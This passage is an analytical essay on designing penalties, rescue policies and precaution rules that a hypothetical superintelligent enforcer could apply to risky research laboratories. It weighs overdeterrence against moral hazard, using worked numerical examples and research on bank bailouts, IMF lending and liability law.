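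Destroying a laboratory's project is more wasteful than fining it. In the example, destroying work worth 4.56 after each crisis would deter the laboratory as much as a fine of 4.56. But society would also lose the work, and society's net benefit would be about −0.2, lower than with no penalty. If the work is worth continuing, the enforcer should hand it to another laboratory, so that only the original owners lose it. This would also penalise owners who couldn't afford a fine. But any of these penalties weakens the value effect, as do the penalty rates that Castiglionesi and Wagner criticised.

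The enforcer could reserve leniency afterwards for laboratories that had behaved well, but this may be hard to sustain when the stakes are high. Kaplan and Shim (2021), in *Global Contagion and IMF Credit Cycles*, find that the International Monetary Fund makes large loans and overlooks broken conditions when a crisis seems likely to spread between countries. When it sees little risk of this, it lends less, sets stricter conditions and is willing to cut a country off.

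Minimum precautions avoid some of these problems because they apply before a crisis. A regulator who could hold the laboratory to x = 0.355 would not need to fine it for each rescue. Craswell points out that if people who meet a clear standard are certain to escape punishment, even an unlimited penalty for breaking it causes no overdeterrence. But a standard that is too strict will still stop useful work, and one that is easy to satisfy on paper will prevent little dangerous work.

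Insurers could help to enforce precautions. According to Trout, they can make policyholders bear part of each loss, monitor them, and refuse to cover careless ones. Insurance reduces harm only if these measures outweigh the carelessness that cover encourages. Some insurers have underpriced risks to win business or encouraged superficial compliance. Trout expects insurers to do the most good with catastrophes that hurt people other than a company's customers, because market pressure does little to prevent those.

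The table marks a prediction as "evidence" if somebody has measured a similar effect in people or institutions, "theory" if it comes from a published model, and "inference" if it extends such work to a new case. Applying any row to a superintelligent enforcer is a further inference.

| Part of the mandate | Encourages too much risk | Encourages too much caution | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Rescue at the last minute | Penalties at the first sign of danger | Mixed evidence from bank supervision; theory from Garoupa and Obidzinski |
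| The laboratory's own losses | The enforcer restores them | The enforcer leaves even blameless laboratories with large losses | Inference from studies of bank guarantees |
| Consequences of needing rescue | None | Heavy fines or loss of the project | Evidence on lawsuits from NBER; inference for loss of the project |
| Leniency for good conduct | The enforcer waives its conditions in a large crisis | Nobody knows what counts as good conduct | Evidence from Kaplan and Shim on waivers; inference on the caution |
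| Trigger | Narrow | Wide, with automatic penalties | Theory from Kaplow |
| Detection | The enforcer often fails to identify who was reckless | The enforcer often punishes harmless work | Theory from Calfee and Craswell |
| Precautions required in advance | None, or only on paper | Stricter than the danger justifies | Theory from Farhi and Tirole on banks' cash; inference for laboratories |

### Danger just below the trigger

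In Calfee and Craswell's simplest model, people who know the legal limit go up to it. This does no harm if the limit marks the best level of care. But a last-resort enforcer's limit marks the point where catastrophe begins, and conduct well short of that can still be very harmful.

Suppose the enforcer acts only against experiments that could kill at least 10 million people, and closes any laboratory that attempts one. To avoid closure, a laboratory switches from a project with a 1 per cent chance of killing 12 million people to one with a 5 per cent chance of killing 9 million. Expected deaths without intervention rise from 120,000 to 450,000, but the enforcer no longer intervenes. Several laboratories might also run projects that are each below the limit but could together cause a larger disaster.

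If the enforcer kept its limit vague, laboratories would have to guess how close they could go, and the cautious ones might stay much further back than necessary. Changing how the penalty grows with the size of the breach is more promising. Calfee and Craswell show that under an uncertain limit, people may take too much care if even a slight breach makes them liable for the full harm, but they always take too little if they pay only for the harm beyond what the limit allows. The best penalty for a slight breach depends on how the chance of punishment changes as behaviour improves.

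None of this restrains a laboratory that is safely below the limit, so human regulators would need rules that start well below it.

### Bold laboratories and cautious ones

A mandate can produce too much risk and too much caution at once, because people may have different expectations of how it will be enforced. Suppose the fine is 6 and there are two laboratories like the one in the example. The owners of the first have powerful friends and expect never to pay. The directors of the second expect to pay every time, including after false alarms, which occur at a rate of 0.5x. The first laboratory chooses x = 0.56 and the second chooses 0.14. Society gets 35 per cent less benefit than if both had chosen the best level, 0.355, but an official who looked only at their average of 0.35 would think the fine was working.

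Changing the fine would affect only the cautious laboratory. A higher fine would make it even more cautious, and a lower one would help it. The bold laboratory will remain reckless unless its owners come to believe that they will pay the fine.

*The IMF As a Biased Global Insurance Mechanism* (2018) argues that the International Monetary Fund creates more moral hazard among states with political influence over it, because they can expect to lose less from risky lending and policies. It links this bias to the size of states' foreign currency reserves and to financial crises. A superintelligent enforcer might not have political favourites, but laboratories could still believe that it did.

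Temperament could have the same effect as influence. Some directors will mostly notice that the enforcer has stopped every crisis so far, while others will remember the one colleague it ruined by mistake. This is an inference, since studies of rescue and of defensive medicine look at different people. An experiment could easily test it by giving everyone the same chance of rescue and the same chance of a mistaken fine.

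### Would a more capable enforcer solve the problem?

A superintelligent enforcer that stopped every crisis and never punished anybody by mistake might avoid both kinds of harm, but the rules would have to change as the enforcer improved. If the enforcer in the example stops 99 per cent of crises instead of 90, the best level of risk is 0.53, and a laboratory that pays no fine chooses 0.596. That difference is much smaller than before, and a fine of only 1.32 removes it. If the enforcer never fails, the right fine is 1, which covers the cost of intervening. But if the enforcer improves and the old fine of 4.56 stays in place, the laboratory chooses 0.37, which is far too cautious.

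But better information can make matters worse. *The Wrong Kind of Information* (Kuvalekar, Ramos and Schneider, 2021) studies people who must decide whether to go ahead with a risky project. They have some information that a court can check later, such as test results, and some that it cannot, such as their professional judgement. To deter people who would go ahead with anything, the court punishes failures. Well-meaning people may then ignore their own judgement and do whatever looks safest on the evidence the court can check.

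A simplified example shows how better records can make this worse. An experiment is equally likely to succeed, which is worth 1, or fail, which is worth −1. A good director wants only experiments that will probably succeed, while a reckless one gains 1 from any experiment. The written records are right 60 per cent of the time, and a director's own judgement 80 per cent. The enforcer sees only the records, and fines a laboratory if its experiment fails after the records predicted failure.

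If the records are unfavourable but the director's judgement is favourable, the experiment has a 73 per cent chance of success and should go ahead. A good director will proceed in this case if the fine is below 1.67. If the records and the director's judgement are both unfavourable, a fine above 1.17 will stop a reckless director. A fine of 1.4 meets both conditions.

Suppose the records improve and are right 70 per cent of the time. A good director who disagrees with them has more reason to fear failure, and will proceed only if the fine is below 0.71. Stopping the reckless director still takes a fine above 1.11, so no single fine can stop him and let the good director proceed against the records. If three-quarters of directors are good, the average result under the best possible fine falls from 0.275 to 0.25, even though the records have improved.

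In Kuvalekar and colleagues' model, better unverifiable information always helps. An enforcer that knew what the director honestly believed could avoid the problem in this example by fining only those who went ahead against both the records and their own judgement. But the enforcer would have to know people's thoughts, which better laboratory sensors alone would not reveal, and many people would object to that intrusion even if it made the fines fairer.

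The enforcer would also have to use its information well. *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (2024) models an authority that cannot commit to a monitoring policy. A larger penalty lets the authority deter people with less monitoring. If an offence is worth 1 to the offender, a 20 per cent chance of being monitored is enough when the penalty is 5, and a 10 per cent chance is enough when the penalty is 10. But a larger penalty reliably reduces offences only if the authority makes the best use of its data over time.

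Overdeterrence also depends on what people believe about the enforcer. In the Jordanian survey, 60.7 per cent of doctors rated their understanding of the country's medical liability law as poor. An enforcer that never punished anyone unfairly could still frighten laboratories that did not understand its rules, and the rules of a far more intelligent enforcer might be harder to understand.

### Which error is worse?

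The case for worrying more about risk than caution is strongest when a catastrophe would be permanent. If the enforcer stops 90 per cent of crises and the harm to society from a catastrophe is 111 or more instead of 40, the best level of risk in the example is zero. A fine that made the laboratory close would then have the right effect. Closing it by mistake could be reversed, unlike extinction. Fines may also fail to deter owners who have little to lose.

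The case for worrying more about too much caution than too much risk is strongest when the enforcer is very reliable. If it stops 99.9 per cent of crises, the best level of risk falls to zero only when the harm from a catastrophe reaches about 11,000. When the harm is smaller, extra caution prevents few catastrophes but can prevent much useful work. Nobody can count the patients who would have lived if fear had not stopped a laboratory from developing a medicine, so the enforcer might face little pressure to relax its rules.

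Too much caution may also increase the danger. If fines and false alarms drive out the careful laboratories, their customers and staff may move to reckless ones that never expected to pay the fines. A mandate that looks strict could then leave more of the research to the people it is least able to deter.

The right penalties depend on how reliable the enforcer is, so one option is to start with strict penalties and relax them as its record grows. This could take a long time, because even an unreliable enforcer may stop its first few crises.
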